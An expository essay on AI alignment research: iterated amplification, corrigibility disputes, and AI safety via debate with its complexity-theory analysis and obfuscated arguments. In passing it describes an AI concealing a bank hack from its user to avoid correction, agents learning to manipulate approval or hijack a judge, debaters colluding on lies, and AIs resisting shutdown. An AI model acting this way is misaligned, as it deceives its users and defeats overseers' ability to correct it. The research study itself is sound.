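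Langlois objected that protecting each worker does not protect the system. Workers in meta-execution could build a Turing-complete system, one that can carry out any computation given enough time and memory, by storing a program's data in one message and its current position in another. A particular system might not be Turing complete, but computing systems easily become so. The single processor instruction that copies data from one place to another is enough. In return-oriented programming, hackers who cannot add their own code chain together fragments of code already on the machine, which often lets them compute anything they like. Langlois therefore expected any system useful for general questions to be Turing complete. An attacker could then write a question that makes the system run the attacker's program, even though each worker sees only a harmless fragment.

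He added a point from Saunders that makes the problem worse. If such attacks are unavoidable, the remaining hope is that they are hard to find or rarely work. But workers who see very little are also less likely to notice an attack under way, so the system may lose as much security as each worker gains.

Christiano called the comment an "intuition pump" for thinking that security amplification is harder than it looks, which seems fair. Turing completeness means that an attack probably exists, but security amplification is meant only to make the simplest attack more complex, and Langlois did not estimate how complex that attack would be. Christiano had himself worried that harmful patterns might spread through a group whose members were all behaving well. He thought that applying security amplification to whole groups as well as individuals would probably deal with such patterns, but he said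 he lacked the tools to analyse the problem.

### What workers cannot do in small pieces

The system also loses some of its abilities when it works in small pieces, as Dai had been pointing out for some time. In March 2016 he had asked Christiano whether he could think of the first agent as a human mind running on a computer, which works for one day, writes down what it wants to save, and is then reset. Christiano did not object. That October Christiano introduced security amplification, and the workers became much less like people. In a later thread, Dai said that even readers who understood the new design might still rely on intuitions from the old one, and he wished Christiano had warned them in big letters to discard those intuitions.

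The argument continued in 2017 in the comments on Dewey (2017), *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work*, in which Dewey judged research on learning to reason from humans more promising than MIRI's theoretical programme. Dai thought Christiano's approach was one of the most promising available, but had been examined too little to support that comparison. He asked how short-lived people who do not know their own values could break down an arbitrary task and perform it both safely and as well as any competitor. He had also noticed that Christiano had added notes to a post from March 2016. In one, Christiano wrote that meta-execution now seemed the ingredient furthest from existing machine learning practice, and that it was not obvious that it could work.

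Dai's best example was translation. Someone fluent in French and English has learned far more about both languages than they can put into words, and can use that knowledge only by reading a sentence and translating it. If the sentence is split among several workers who each see a few words, most of that knowledge is lost.

Christiano proposed breaking the task down anyway and accepting worse translations. After enough rounds, the system might not know French at all and could only recommend a dictionary. In *Universality and security amplification*, he called the result an "impoverished overseer", able to answer only the billion most common questions. He hoped that enough copies of it could still reason about anything, and that the system could learn to get the missing knowledge from books or people.

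A reader of the prize announcement asked Christiano what kind of argument had changed his mind before. He named a comment on security amplification, apparently one of Dai's, that "forced me to lower my overall goals", though he believed that the scheme survived in a slightly different form.

Dai (2018), in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, applied the same reasoning to corrigibility. To help a user while leaving them in control, a person forms a picture of the user, interprets the request in light of it, and weighs the request against the user's other values. Much of this relies on knowledge that people cannot put into words and can apply only to a whole, meaningful request. If security requires that workers see only fragments, they cannot use most of that knowledge. Dai concluded that the system would take requests too literally and lack independent judgement about what the user needs.

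He also considered whether the system could learn these things from outside sources, as Christiano had suggested for translation. In that case, he did not see why anyone should use amplification instead of ordinary machine learning. The danger would also return in another form, because the system could corrupt the people it was learning from by asking them large questions. If it asked only small ones, it would miss what it needed.

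Part of the disagreement turned out to be about the word "corrigible". Christiano's post *Corrigibility* counts helping users make better decisions and clarify their preferences as part of corrigibility, so Dai assumed that a corrigible system had to be good at understanding people. Christiano meant only that it does its best. In one example, a user asks an AI to make money and it hacks into a bank, not knowing that the user would object. Christiano considered this a failure of competence that a reasonably able system would avoid. The AI would be incorrigible if it hid the hacking because it knew that the user would otherwise correct it. He hoped that if a system avoided this kind of concealment, its other mistakes would be corrected over time. Dai said that he had seriously misunderstood the term. Christiano admitted that his post had been unclear, and judged the objection reasonable but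 not decisive.

Narrowing the meaning of corrigibility makes it easier to achieve but does not make the system more capable. Dai made this point more sharply in the prize thread, writing that the scheme could at best be aligned, if workers broke tasks down far enough, or perform as well as the best AI systems, if they did not, but not both. Christiano replied that he was trying to match only certain reinforcement learning methods, and that learning from people who might be corrupted was a separate problem.

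Christiano and Dai also tried to work out how the system would translate. Christiano suggested splitting a sentence in two, listing the possible meanings of each half, and asking which combinations were plausible. Dai gave him a test sentence that began "Some of the undisciplined children in his class couldn't sit still". It can mean that only some of the undisciplined children were restless, or that the class contained some undisciplined children, who could not sit still. Christiano found the first reading easily, but was not sure that the procedure would reach the second without searching a very large database of examples.

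Dai also pointed out that neural networks in 2018 could learn to translate from pairs of sentences but, as far as he knew, could not learn to apply linguistics to translation. If the workers needed linguistics to translate a text in pieces, the safe system would have to learn a harder skill than its unsafe competitor. Christiano agreed that this was a general restriction on iterated amplification.

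Saunders described the choice as a trade-off over how much each overseer sees. A high-bandwidth overseer receives the whole input at once, while a low-bandwidth one receives it in small pieces. Saunders thought that if overseers saw more, the system could be competent but might start optimising for something its user does not want. If they saw very little, it could avoid that but might be too incompetent to be useful. He did not know whether any point in between was good enough on both counts, and wanted to find out through experiments such as Ought's. Dai was also unsure and wanted experiments, and had sent his post to Ought's founder, Andreas Stuhlmüller.

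### Alignment on new tasks

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, questioned whether an AI system can pass on its alignment to another. In *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* (2018), he argued that AI systems are aligned only for particular tasks and at particular levels of power. A spam filter, for example, is safe as long as it cannot influence who sends messages. A training process might therefore preserve an agent's good behaviour on its old tasks, but iterated amplification gives each new agent harder tasks and more options, and the old agent's good behaviour is little evidence of how the new agent will handle them.

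Armstrong also described how the process could produce manipulation that no one intended. Suppose a person asks several copies of an agent for a plan and stops as soon as one produces a plan the person likes. Distillation then trains the next agent to produce acceptable plans as quickly as possible. After a few rounds, the agents become very good at getting the person's approval, and the person relies on the same agents to check for manipulation. Armstrong thought this flaw would be easy to patch, but he did not trust a method whose safety depended on finding and patching every flaw.

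Dai replied that Armstrong had left out corrigibility, and that learning it may tolerate more errors than learning the user's values, but warned that this advantage might not be real. Armstrong responded in *The limits of corrigibility* (2018) that, outside a few simple examples, an AI cannot be corrigible in the strong sense without working out what people value. Christiano agreed that nobody had precisely defined a useful concept of corrigibility, if one existed, and that nobody had a training method they believed would produce it.

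In the prize thread, one entrant argued that every round of amplification brings up questions unlike those the earlier agents trained on, so nobody can test in advance whether the agents will recognise questions they can't handle. Christiano said the scheme did not quite work as the entrant described, but he agreed that it needs guarantees for situations that nobody can sample beforehand. He answered that a wrong guess about what people want is acceptable if the agent treats the guess as provisional and does nothing irreversible. He was optimistic that an agent could learn this, though he called it possibly the "diciest part of the scheme".

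Later work has made more progress on a narrower kind of corrigibility, in which an AI accepts shutdown or changes to its goals. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives a proof for a simple off-switch game and extends it to agents that copy themselves. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2026) describes a way to make nearly any goal corrigible without sacrificing performance, and notes that the existing literature had no goals that were both corrigible and competitive. Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares remain doubtful. In *"Intelligent" (Usually) Implies "Incorrigible"*, from the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that an AI with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being shut down. Christiano's 2018 scheme needed the broader kind of corrigibility to last through every round of training.

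## How debate grew out of amplification, and the game proposed in May 2018

In debate, two AI systems learn to argue against each other before a judge who picks the winner. Irving and colleagues proposed it in May 2018, five months before the amplification paper came out, though the idea of amplification came first. They write that they "found debate while trying to better understand amplification". Amplification relies on people to break hard questions into easier ones, and Dai and other critics had been asking whether people could do this well enough. Debate gives most of that job to the AI systems.

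### Where the idea came from

Irving gave a fuller account in a podcast interview, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019). He had been discussing amplification with Christiano, and he worried that splitting every question into a tree of subquestions would be too inefficient to compete with unsafe methods. He was also considering a simpler scheme, in which an AI system answers a question and a person judges the answer. If the answer is too hard to judge, a second module explains it, and if that explanation is too hard, a third explains the explanation. For a long time this seemed to him like "ridiculous epicycles" with no clear end.

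Then DeepMind's AlphaGo became very strong at Go, and its search through possible moves also improved its own training signal. Irving saw that if the second module looked for flaws in the answer and the third looked for flaws in the second's criticisms, the modules would be playing a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Machine learning was already good at such games. His description of AlphaGo fits AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in October 2017, better than the original AlphaGo, which did not use search in training. The idea therefore probably took shape in late 2017.

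In the LessWrong comments on the paper by Irving and colleagues, Christiano said that in 2015 his main argument for debates had been that a debater could steer training towards a mistake buried deep in an amplification tree. He did not say where he had made this argument. If he remembered the date correctly, Irving's contribution was more the zero-sum game and the prospect of training on it by self-play than the idea of having AI systems argue.

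The evidence for other influences is weaker. Computer scientists have long used two-player games to define classes of hard problems, and the paper uses these definitions to prove that debate with an idealised judge could settle any question in PSPACE. Irving's chain of modules has the same structure as these games, but he doesn't mention complexity theory when he recounts how debate originated. Legal argument seems to have been only an analogy. In OpenAI's announcement, Irving and colleagues compare the agents to expert witnesses trying to convince a jury, and in the paper they recommend studying when legal arguments reach the truth.

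The paper also cites Yudkowsky's AI-box experiment of 2002, in which a person playing an AI confined to a text channel tries to persuade another person to let it out. It serves as a warning about what a persuasive AI could do to a judge, and there is no sign that it inspired the game. The acknowledgements mention "many useful discussions" at an AI strategy retreat that the Future of Humanity Institute ran in January 2018, particularly with David Manley. Those discussions may have improved the proposal, but Irving does not trace the idea to them. The authors also thank Jan Leike for comments on early versions, so he knew about debate well before he led DeepMind's November paper.

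Others had similar ideas. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* mentions Stuart Armstrong's "Devil's advocate AI" of 2017 as an example of a debate where one side sees the other's answer before choosing its own. Gordon Seidoh Worley wrote in *Thoughts on AI safety via debate* that he had considered the approach before the paper appeared and did not think it would work. Neither case shows that these ideas influenced OpenAI's version.

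### The rules of the game

The simplest version has five rules:

1. Both agents see a question.
2. Each agent states an answer, and the two answers can be the same.
3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides who won.
5. One agent's win is the other's loss, and each agent tries to win as often as it can.

The judge gets plain instructions, such as to reward whichever agent said the truest and most useful thing. After training, people can stop at the second step and use the answer, because an agent that has learned to expect a challenge should open with an answer it can defend. They can also run the debate and judge it themselves to learn the reasons.

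Both agents can be copies of one neural network, which gives them similar abilities and lets them improve together, as in AlphaZero's self-play. Human judges are expensive, so a reward model can learn to predict their verdicts and decide most debates. This resembles the 2017 method of learning from human preferences, except that people judge debate transcripts instead of video clips.

The judge does not have to read everything the agents have read or written. Irving gives the example of two agents that each write a 300-page book and then debate which is better. If one book contains a subtle and malicious argument, the other agent only has to point to that passage. This works only if the agents cannot fake the passages they reveal. For example, they cannot usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if the judge never sees the coin.

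Under the 2018 rules, the judge says nothing until the end. Irving came to think this was wrong, partly because of an informal debate at OpenAI about quantum computing. He argued for the true answer, but the judge had misunderstood how he framed the question. Nobody noticed, and his side looked harder to defend than it was. He later told Filan (2022), in *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving*, that the judge needs to ask questions and say what they think during the debate. He expected agents to learn to invite this, because an agent that waits until the end to find out what the judge believes may lose unexpectedly.

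Filan asked whether this would make it easier for an agent to manipulate the judge. Irving thought the benefits were much larger than the risk, and said he would not feel safe with a malicious debater whose only weakness was a poor understanding of people.

### Alaska, Bali and the passport

In the paper's example, someone asks where to go on holiday. One agent, Alice, says Alaska, and the other, Bob, says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead. Alice then points out that the person's passport will not arrive in time for a trip to Bali, and Bob answers that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them resigns because they have nothing to add that might change the judge's mind.

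The debate should not end when the judge feels ready to decide. The judge might have chosen Bali after the opening answers, without thinking of the passport, or Alaska after Alice's objection, without knowing about the expedited service.

The agents leave out most of what someone could say about the choice, including Bali's beaches and Alaska's pleasant summers. If Alice changed her answer to Hawaii halfway through, she would lose, even if Hawaii were the best destination, because Bali was enough to beat Alaska. Punishing her for learning something would be silly in an ordinary conversation, but the example describes agents at the end of training, when Alice should have opened with Hawaii.

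To see why such a narrow exchange can be enough, suppose that an agent can choose from ten statements at each turn and that a debate lasts six turns. The million possible debates form a tree, and the judge reads one path through it. If Alice's answer is wrong, Bob has some attack that she cannot meet, and a strong Bob will choose it. If she survives his best attack, his weaker ones would have failed too. Similarly, one game of Go between two professionals gives an amateur some idea of who is better. 80,000 Hours (2018) makes the same point about the best attack in the notes to its interview with Christiano, and adds that an answer may survive every attack and still be wrong.

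The argument relies heavily on Bob's ability to find the best attack. In Irving's example, Alice claims that there are no black swans, but the world contains exactly one. Bob can win by pointing to it, but if he is too weak to find it, Alice wins with a false answer.

It also relies on the rule that an agent only needs to show that one of its opponent's arguments is bad. Human debaters may find this odd, because a team in competitive debating loses credit if it leaves any argument unanswered. Without the rule, the judge would have to follow many branches of the tree. The authors worry that a judge may keep believing an emotionally powerful point after the agent who made it has been caught misleading them about another.

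The rule is awkward when an answer rests on many pieces of weak evidence. The paper suggests that agents state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the agent who made it overstated it. Dai replied in the comments that even an honest, well-calibrated Alice will be overconfident about as often as she is underconfident, so Bob can study half of her points twice as closely and attack the one where she was most overconfident. Christiano was fairly optimistic that some mechanism could fix this.

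Dai also found the holiday debate unrealistic, since an Alice who knew about expedited passports would not have raised the passport. Irving agreed that the example was too simple, and that nobody had a satisfying picture of a debate between nearly perfect players. If honesty wins, as the authors hope, both agents will usually give the same true answer, and what they say afterwards won't matter. Irving was more concerned that, near that point, both agents might prefer to agree on a slightly wrong answer.

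### The claim that everything depends on

The paper's central claim is that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The authors consider this an empirical matter, so it could be true for some questions and judges but not others.

This seems likely because a lie has to fit the facts around it, and each challenge forces the liar to be more specific. Irving imagines a debater who claims that quantum computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions are easy to check. The opponent asks for an algorithm. The liar can refuse, which looks bad, or make one up. If the liar makes one up, the opponent can work through it until the disagreement comes down to a piece of algebra that the judge can check.

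If the central claim is true, the authors hope for three further things:

- In every Nash equilibrium, meaning any pair of strategies that neither agent can improve by changing only its own, both agents try to tell the truth as convincingly as possible.
- Self-play can find something close to an equilibrium, and training remains stable there.
- At equilibrium, the agents are about as capable as agents trained without any safety measures.

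None of these follows automatically. Lies might be easy to refute in principle, but training might never find the refutations, and a method that finds them might still be too inefficient to compete. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* deals only with optimal play. In its simplest model, each argument reveals one fact to a judge who reasons perfectly about the evidence. Debate then leads to the truth if each agent has at least as many turns as there are relevant facts, because an honest agent can reveal them all without help. With fewer turns, debate may not lead to the truth.

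OpenAI soon began testing the claim on people. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes research from the second half of 2019 on how evaluators can get correct answers from experts in fields the evaluators do not know. In August 2026 Irving told 80,000 Hours about experiments in which people debated physics problems. The researchers found and fixed several flaws in the rules, then got stuck on one. A dishonest debater could win with a long, plausible argument that contained a mistake neither debater could find. The honest debater could say that something was wrong but not where, and the dishonest debater could ask why they couldn't locate the mistake.

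Researchers call these obfuscated arguments. They are a serious problem for the central claim because they are lies that are easier to tell than to refute. Irving said there was still no good solution, and that amplification and other scalable oversight methods have the same problem. He also said that debates between AI systems still broke down after a few turns, so experiments on them give little evidence of how debaters that are much stronger would behave.

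### The paper's own worries

The authors give ten reasons why debate might fail, several of which concern the judge. People tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe, which psychologists call belief bias. If Alice opens with a popular falsehood, Bob's best reply may depend on a premise that both agents accept but the judge does not. The authors suggest taking a majority vote among several judges, training judges, or giving more weight to people who judge well. Tests of cognitive ability and open-mindedness partly predict who is prone to belief bias. The authors admit that strong agents would also learn to influence this bias, which helps only if bias is easier to reduce than to increase.

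A judge may also lack the concepts needed to follow an argument. The paper gives the example of a proof thousands of pages long in a branch of mathematics the judge has never seen. Alice claims that the first mistake is a particular lemma on page 1729. The agents narrow their disagreement to a single inference, perhaps that if forgetful functors are unique and left adjoints are unique, then a certain free functor is unique. Someone who knows none of these terms might still see that the conclusion follows. Alice cannot then point to another line, because she has committed to where the first mistake is.

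The authors expect this example to leave readers uneasy, and it should, because it relies on a formal proof, while people often reason with concepts that nobody knows how to formalise. The authors write that a successful lie could be disastrous, but they would accept a debate that ends with an honest admission of ignorance, and they want judges to reward an agent that can defend such an admission.

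Training might also cycle. Both agents could learn to be honest, then forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, and then one could start lying again and win. Training against a pool of earlier opponents sometimes prevents such cycles. Later versions of AlphaGo trained without one, but the authors knew of no theory for predicting when self-play will converge.

The last of the ten worries has the heading "Training superhuman AI to be convincing sounds dangerous!" The authors had considered rewarding both agents when both seem honest, but they preferred to keep the agents opposed because a shared reward would let them cooperate on a consistent set of lies. They point out that the rules assign neither agent to defend a falsehood, and that judges can punish misleading statements once an opponent exposes them. But a losing agent has a reason to gamble, as players do in Go, and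 might do so by misleading the judge. Having the judge award points instead of a simple win or loss could make this less attractive.

The most extreme form of persuasion would be an argument that takes control of the judge. The paper's defence is to keep statements so short that an attack would need several of them, giving Bob time to warn the judge. Dai asked how anyone could know that Bob would recognise every such attack and explain it before it worked. Christiano replied, "I'm not sold on debate as a defense against this kind of attack." He said the paper's wording was a compromise among the authors, though close to his own view.

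Debate may also need more capacity than other methods, since the agents have to argue as well as find answers. The authors hope that looking for counterarguments is a good way to think anyway. Irving gave a simple case in which debate looks slow. To settle the average height of everyone in the world, the agents would have to keep halving the population, which takes about 33 steps for eight billion people. Choosing one person at random and scoring each agent on the squared error of its estimate would take a couple of steps, and the best strategy would be to state the true average. He thought that vaguer statistical intuition, such as a feeling that it will rain tomorrow, would be harder to include.

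### Debate beside amplification

The authors divide amplification into three modules and match each with a part of debate:

| Job | Amplification | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Propose an answer | An answerer | One debater |
| Choose what to examine next | A questioner, which imitates people's subquestions | The other debater, which tries to win |
| Decide on the result | A checker, which imitates how people combine the answers | A human judge, or a model of one |

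The important difference is in the second row. Amplification assumes that people can think of the right subquestions. Irving illustrated the danger of this assumption with a well-known hiring experiment, in which researchers sent employers pairs of résumés that differed only in whether the name sounded white or black. The résumés with white-sounding names got more replies. If well-meaning people use amplification to assess a candidate and none of them thinks to ask whether the name is affecting their judgement, the bias can enter every part of the tree. In a debate, the opposing agent can win by pointing out the bias, and people only have to recognise that the objection is good.

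Debate can also be much shorter. If people can only compare two destinations at a time, amplification needs about ten levels of questions to find the best of 1,000, because each level halves the number of candidates. A debate needs two statements. Alice names a place, and Bob names a better one if he can. Irving said that Christiano and Stuhlmüller preferred people to start with a question such as how to choose a destination well. He found this messier, and doubted that even trained people could reliably break questions down completely.

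Christiano saw another advantage in how debate chooses its training examples. Amplification trains on only a small sample of an enormous tree, so it may never visit the branch that contains a mistake. A debater who benefits from exposing the mistake has a reason to steer the debate to that branch.

Amplification and debate can borrow from each other. Amplification gains the benefits of self-play if the questioner trains to expose inconsistencies in the answerer's work, and debaters can learn from statements that people have written. Christiano described a version of amplification in which the AI proposes two answers and a person asks it subquestions to decide which is better. This is close to debate, except that the AI tries to answer each subquestion as well as it would if asked it on its own, while a statement in a debate only has to help one side.

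Amplification therefore relies more on the people and debate more on the agents, but both need a person to recognise the truth at the end. Dai thought the difficulties of the two approaches were highly correlated. Christiano agreed. In his November 2018 comment on Vika's post, he wrote that debate was not obviously a form of iterated amplification, but that he and Irving expected either both to work or neither. If they were right, debate was of little use as a backup in case amplification failed.

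## Complexity classes as a measure of what a weak judge can supervise

Complexity theory gives one reason to expect amplification and debate to succeed or fail together. The theory sorts problems by how much time and memory they take to solve, and the two schemes match two definitions of the same class of problems. Irving and colleagues used it to ask how hard a question AI systems could learn to answer correctly if they learned only from the verdicts of a judge limited to short calculations.

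### The ladder from P to PSPACE

The size of a question, n, is the number of bits it takes to write down. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³. For n = 100, n³ is a million, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰, which is far too many steps for any computer. The main classes contain yes-or-no questions:

- P contains the questions that an algorithm can answer in polynomial time, such as whether a number is prime.
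- NP contains the questions where every "yes" has a proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. Leike and colleagues give the example of a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once. Finding one can take exponential time with known algorithms, but checking a proposed route is quick.
- The polynomial hierarchy adds a fixed number of alternations between "there is" and "for every". A question on its second level might ask whether there is a plan that survives every possible objection.
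- PSPACE contains the questions that an algorithm can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is who wins a turn-limited game of Go if both sides play perfectly.

Each class includes the ones before it, and most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ.

Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm, H, that reads a question q and whatever the debaters have written, and outputs "true" or "false". The debaters have unlimited computing power. In the table, ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every".

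| Statements | Formula | Class | Kind of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | H(q) | P | Supervised learning |
| 1 | ∃x H(q, x) | NP | Reinforcement learning |
| 2 | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P, the hierarchy's second level | Two-round games |
| n (fixed) | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ … H(q, x₀, x₁, …) | ΣₙP, the hierarchy's nth level | n-round games |
| Polynomially many | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ … H(q, x₀, x₁, …) | PSPACE | Games of variable length |

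In the first row, the judge answers questions directly and the AI learns to copy the answers. The AI can average out the judge's random mistakes but cannot otherwise do better than the judge. In the second row, the AI proposes an answer x and the judge only has to check it. In the third, Alice proposes x and Bob replies with an objection y, so Alice can be sure of winning only if some x survives every y. Each further statement adds another quantifier (∃ or ∀).

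The paper's Theorem 1 covers the last row. For any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play, in a debate with polynomially many steps, solves it. The two-line proof uses a textbook theorem that any PSPACE question can be rewritten as an alternating formula like the one in the last row, with a polynomial-time H at the end. Alice chooses the value after each ∃ and Bob the value after each ∀, so Alice has a winning strategy exactly when the formula is true.

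The proof is short because a formula with alternating quantifiers can be read as a two-player game. The proof also assumes that the designer can choose a judge to suit the problem, which isn't possible with human judges.

### Counting the primes below 16

There are six primes below 16: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Suppose Alice claims there are seven. The judge can add and can test whether one number is prime, but cannot count all the primes. At each step Alice has to split her total between the two halves of the range, and Bob picks a half where her count is wrong.

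| Range | Alice's claim | True count | How Alice divides it | Bob picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 7 | 6 | 4 in 0–7, 3 in 8–15 | 8–15 |
| 8–15 | 3 | 2 | 1 in 8–11, 2 in 12–15 | 12–15 |
| 12–15 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 12–13, 1 in 14–15 | 14–15 |
| 14–15 | 1 | 0 | 0 at 14, 1 at 15 | 15 |

The judge checks that Alice's numbers add up, sees that 15 is 3 × 5, and declares Bob the winner. Alice could have hidden the extra prime in the lower half instead, but Bob would then have challenged that half. At least one of her two numbers must be false because they add up to a false total. If she had claimed six, she could have split the total truthfully every time, and Bob would have had no false number to challenge.

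Doubling the range adds only one round. For numbers of up to 100 bits, 100 rounds settle a count over about 10³⁰ numbers, whereas the fastest method Irving and colleagues cite for computing it would need roughly 10¹⁵ steps. The judge still does some addition and tests one number. However, Alice and Bob have to know the true counts, and the theorem assumes that they can find them.

The same halving settles disputes about long simulations. Alice states the result after all the steps and after half of them, Bob says which half contains a mistake, and they repeat this on that half until they disagree about a single step.

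### Amplification and reward modeling on the same ladder

In amplification, a person counting the primes below 16 would ask one copy of the AI about 0–7 and another about 8–15, then add their answers. Each copy would split its range in the same way. For numbers of up to n bits, this splitting produces a tree with n levels but 2ⁿ numbers at the bottom.

A tree of this kind can handle any PSPACE problem. To find the state of a computation after 1,024 steps, the person asks one copy for the state after 512 steps, then gives that state to another copy and asks for the state 512 steps later. Ten levels of halving reduce the questions to single steps. A computation with polynomial memory has at most exponentially many states, so it either finishes within exponentially many steps or repeats itself forever. A polynomial number of levels is therefore enough. Conversely, a computer can evaluate such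 a tree with little memory, because it only has to track one branch at a time.

The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger extended the comparison to other proposals in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020). He proved that plain HCH reaches PSPACE if each person carries out one step of a computation and passes the result to the next copy. His follow-up, *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, raised this to EXP, the problems solvable in exponential time, and put recursive reward modeling in the same class. If people can also pass pointers to unlimited amounts of text, HCH can decide anything that a computer can decide. The last two results exceed PSPACE because the idealised tree can go as deep as the computation needs, so they are weak evidence that amplification would do better than debate in practice.

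Leike and colleagues used the same kind of formula for reward modeling. An agent proposes a behaviour x and the user judges it, which corresponds to ∃x φ(x), where φ is the user's verdict. If a second agent helps evaluate x by producing y, the formula becomes ∃x ∀y φ(x, y), and each further level of helpers adds another quantifier.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* cites the widespread belief that P and NP differ as support for its assumption that evaluating an outcome is often easier than producing it. It also suggests that recursive reward modeling could cover a very wide range of tasks, because mathematicians can write nearly every formal statement they care about with finitely many alternating quantifiers. The paper admits that the assumption about evaluation can fail for yes-or-no questions, where the answer alone gives the user little to evaluate, but argues that it would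 hold again if the user asked for an explanation. The argument from P and NP is only suggestive, since a gap between them would concern the hardest cases of formal problems and would not show that novels or transit plans are easier to judge than to produce.

In the comments on Vika's post about the paper, an anonymous reader objected to the quantifiers, asking where the "for every" is when an agent splits 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 into 1 + 2 and 3 + 4. Leike replied, to the reader's satisfaction, that the example belonged to a different method, in which AI systems imitate how experts break down a task. In recursive reward modeling, one agent might propose a plan and another might point out the plan's biggest weakness, which the human would consider when judging the plan. The first agent wins only if its plan survives every weakness the second could raise.

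Leike's answer works when the helper is looking for faults, but some of the help the paper describes, such as summarising a novel's plot, has no obvious "for every" quantifier.

Christiano defended the analogy differently, arguing that finding the action that maximises an arbitrary reward function is as hard as any problem in NP. If the reward function can call a solver for NP problems, the task moves up a level in the polynomial hierarchy. He added that "the analogy is loose", because a trained agent does not really find the best action at each step.

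### What the analogy leaves out

Irving and colleagues described their complexity arguments as "analogies only" and did not expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. They took the theorem to show that, in principle, the strength of the AI systems and the quality of their training could limit debate, rather than the judge's ability to supervise them. They acknowledged that they had assumed debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge with limited time who makes no errors. The theorem also requires optimal play, which self-play may never reach.

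A commenter on Hubinger's post pointed out another mismatch. Complexity classes describe how work grows with the size of the problem, whereas people have fixed limits. People can solve small NP-complete logic puzzles, which at large sizes are as hard as anything in NP, but nobody can multiply a trillion numbers together, though that problem is in P. Another participant argued that nobody can build machines that solve problems outside P, so safety arguments that assume perfect play can solve them would not apply to any real system. The first commenter thought it was still useful to know what would happen at the optimum.

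"AI safety via debate" also reported that the halving method for simulations fails if the simulation is random. Suppose Alice claims that 100 coin tosses all came up heads. Any single toss that Bob challenges could easily have been heads, yet the whole sequence has a probability of about one in 10³⁰. Fixing the random numbers in advance would make the simulation deterministic and rescue the theorem, but according to the paper, real agents probably could not learn to play the resulting game. Bob might sometimes expose Alice by pointing to a quantity that behaves implausibly over the whole run, though the paper expressed doubt that such a quantity always exists. He could also present a second plausible run with a different outcome, but a dishonest Bob could use the same trick against a fair sample. The paper left the problem open.

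### Obfuscated arguments

The assumption of unlimited computing power turned out to matter most. Barnes and Christiano had already found a way to make debate more powerful in theory by adding cross-examination, in which a debater can question a saved copy of the opponent that has not seen the later debate. This makes it hard for the opponent to change its story to suit the latest challenge. If the debaters have unlimited computing power, cross-examination extends debate to NEXP, the exponential counterpart of NP, where a proof may be exponentially long.

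They then ran into obfuscated arguments, the long arguments with a mistake that neither debater can find. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), give a simplified example about RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes:

1. The dishonest debater claims that the number has no prime factors.
2. The debater picks a suitable number X and argues that there is no prime factor below X and none above it.
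3. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false but cannot say which without factoring the number, which is far too hard.

The honest debater can make a better argument by citing a reliable mathematical test that shows the number is not prime and proving that the test works. But the dishonest debater can reply in the same way, claiming that some step of the proof must be wrong but that it is hard to say which. If the judge checks a random step, the honest argument always passes, but the dishonest one almost always passes too.

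Barnes and Christiano did not think this example would fool anyone, since a judge could learn that proving the test correct is much easier than factoring. They were more worried about a general strategy for defending a false answer. The debater picks a relevant subclaim that would be true about half the time even if the answer is false, argues that it supports the answer, and repeats the process. After ten such subclaims, the chance that all are true is only about one in 1,000 if they are independent, but nobody knows which ones are false.

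They concluded that debaters limited to polynomial time can establish only claims in MA. This class resembles NP, except that the checker can make random choices and can be wrong up to a third of the time. Debate with limited debaters therefore reaches roughly the second row of the ladder rather than PSPACE. It can still help a judge with an argument too long to read, if the debaters have enough computing power to check it. But it can't fulfill the original hope that debaters could reveal selected parts of an argument too large for anyone to write out.

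### Debates that limited debaters can win

Brown-Cohen and colleagues rebuilt the theory in 2023 around this restriction. In their doubly-efficient debate, the question depends on a computation of T steps, some of which require a human judgement. The honest side must be able to win with little more work than the computation takes, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements must also stay small as T grows. People would then have to judge only a fixed number of sentences in a long contract written by an AI.

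They proved versions of this under different assumptions:

- If human judgements are deterministic and the computation uses S units of memory, the debaters need on the order of T log T steps and the judge S log T. A constant number of human judgements is enough. The debaters narrow the dispute by halving, as in the prime example.
- If the debaters can also cross-examine each other, the judge's time falls to the order of l log T, where l is the length of one question to a human. Alice writes out the whole computation, Bob names the place where she made a mistake, and the judge checks only that place.
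- If human judgements vary at random, the number needed is on the order of K², and the honest side wins at least three times in five. Repeating the debate and taking the majority result makes this more reliable.

K measures how sensitive the computation is to changes in the human judgements. If the probability of every human judgement changed by one percentage point, the probability of the final answer could change by at most K points. The third result saves human effort only if K is well below the square root of T, which is 1,000 for a computation of a million steps.

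This result also gives a way to handle random simulations. Alice states the probability of each outcome, and both debaters contribute a random number to decide which one occurs. If either debater picks their number honestly, the other cannot rig the draw.

In the paper's example, a researcher wants to combine studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice excludes one study, predicting a 75 per cent chance that a person would find a clear flaw in its methods. If Bob challenges the prediction, several people look at the study. Alice wins if the share who find a clear flaw is close enough to 75 per cent; otherwise, Bob wins.

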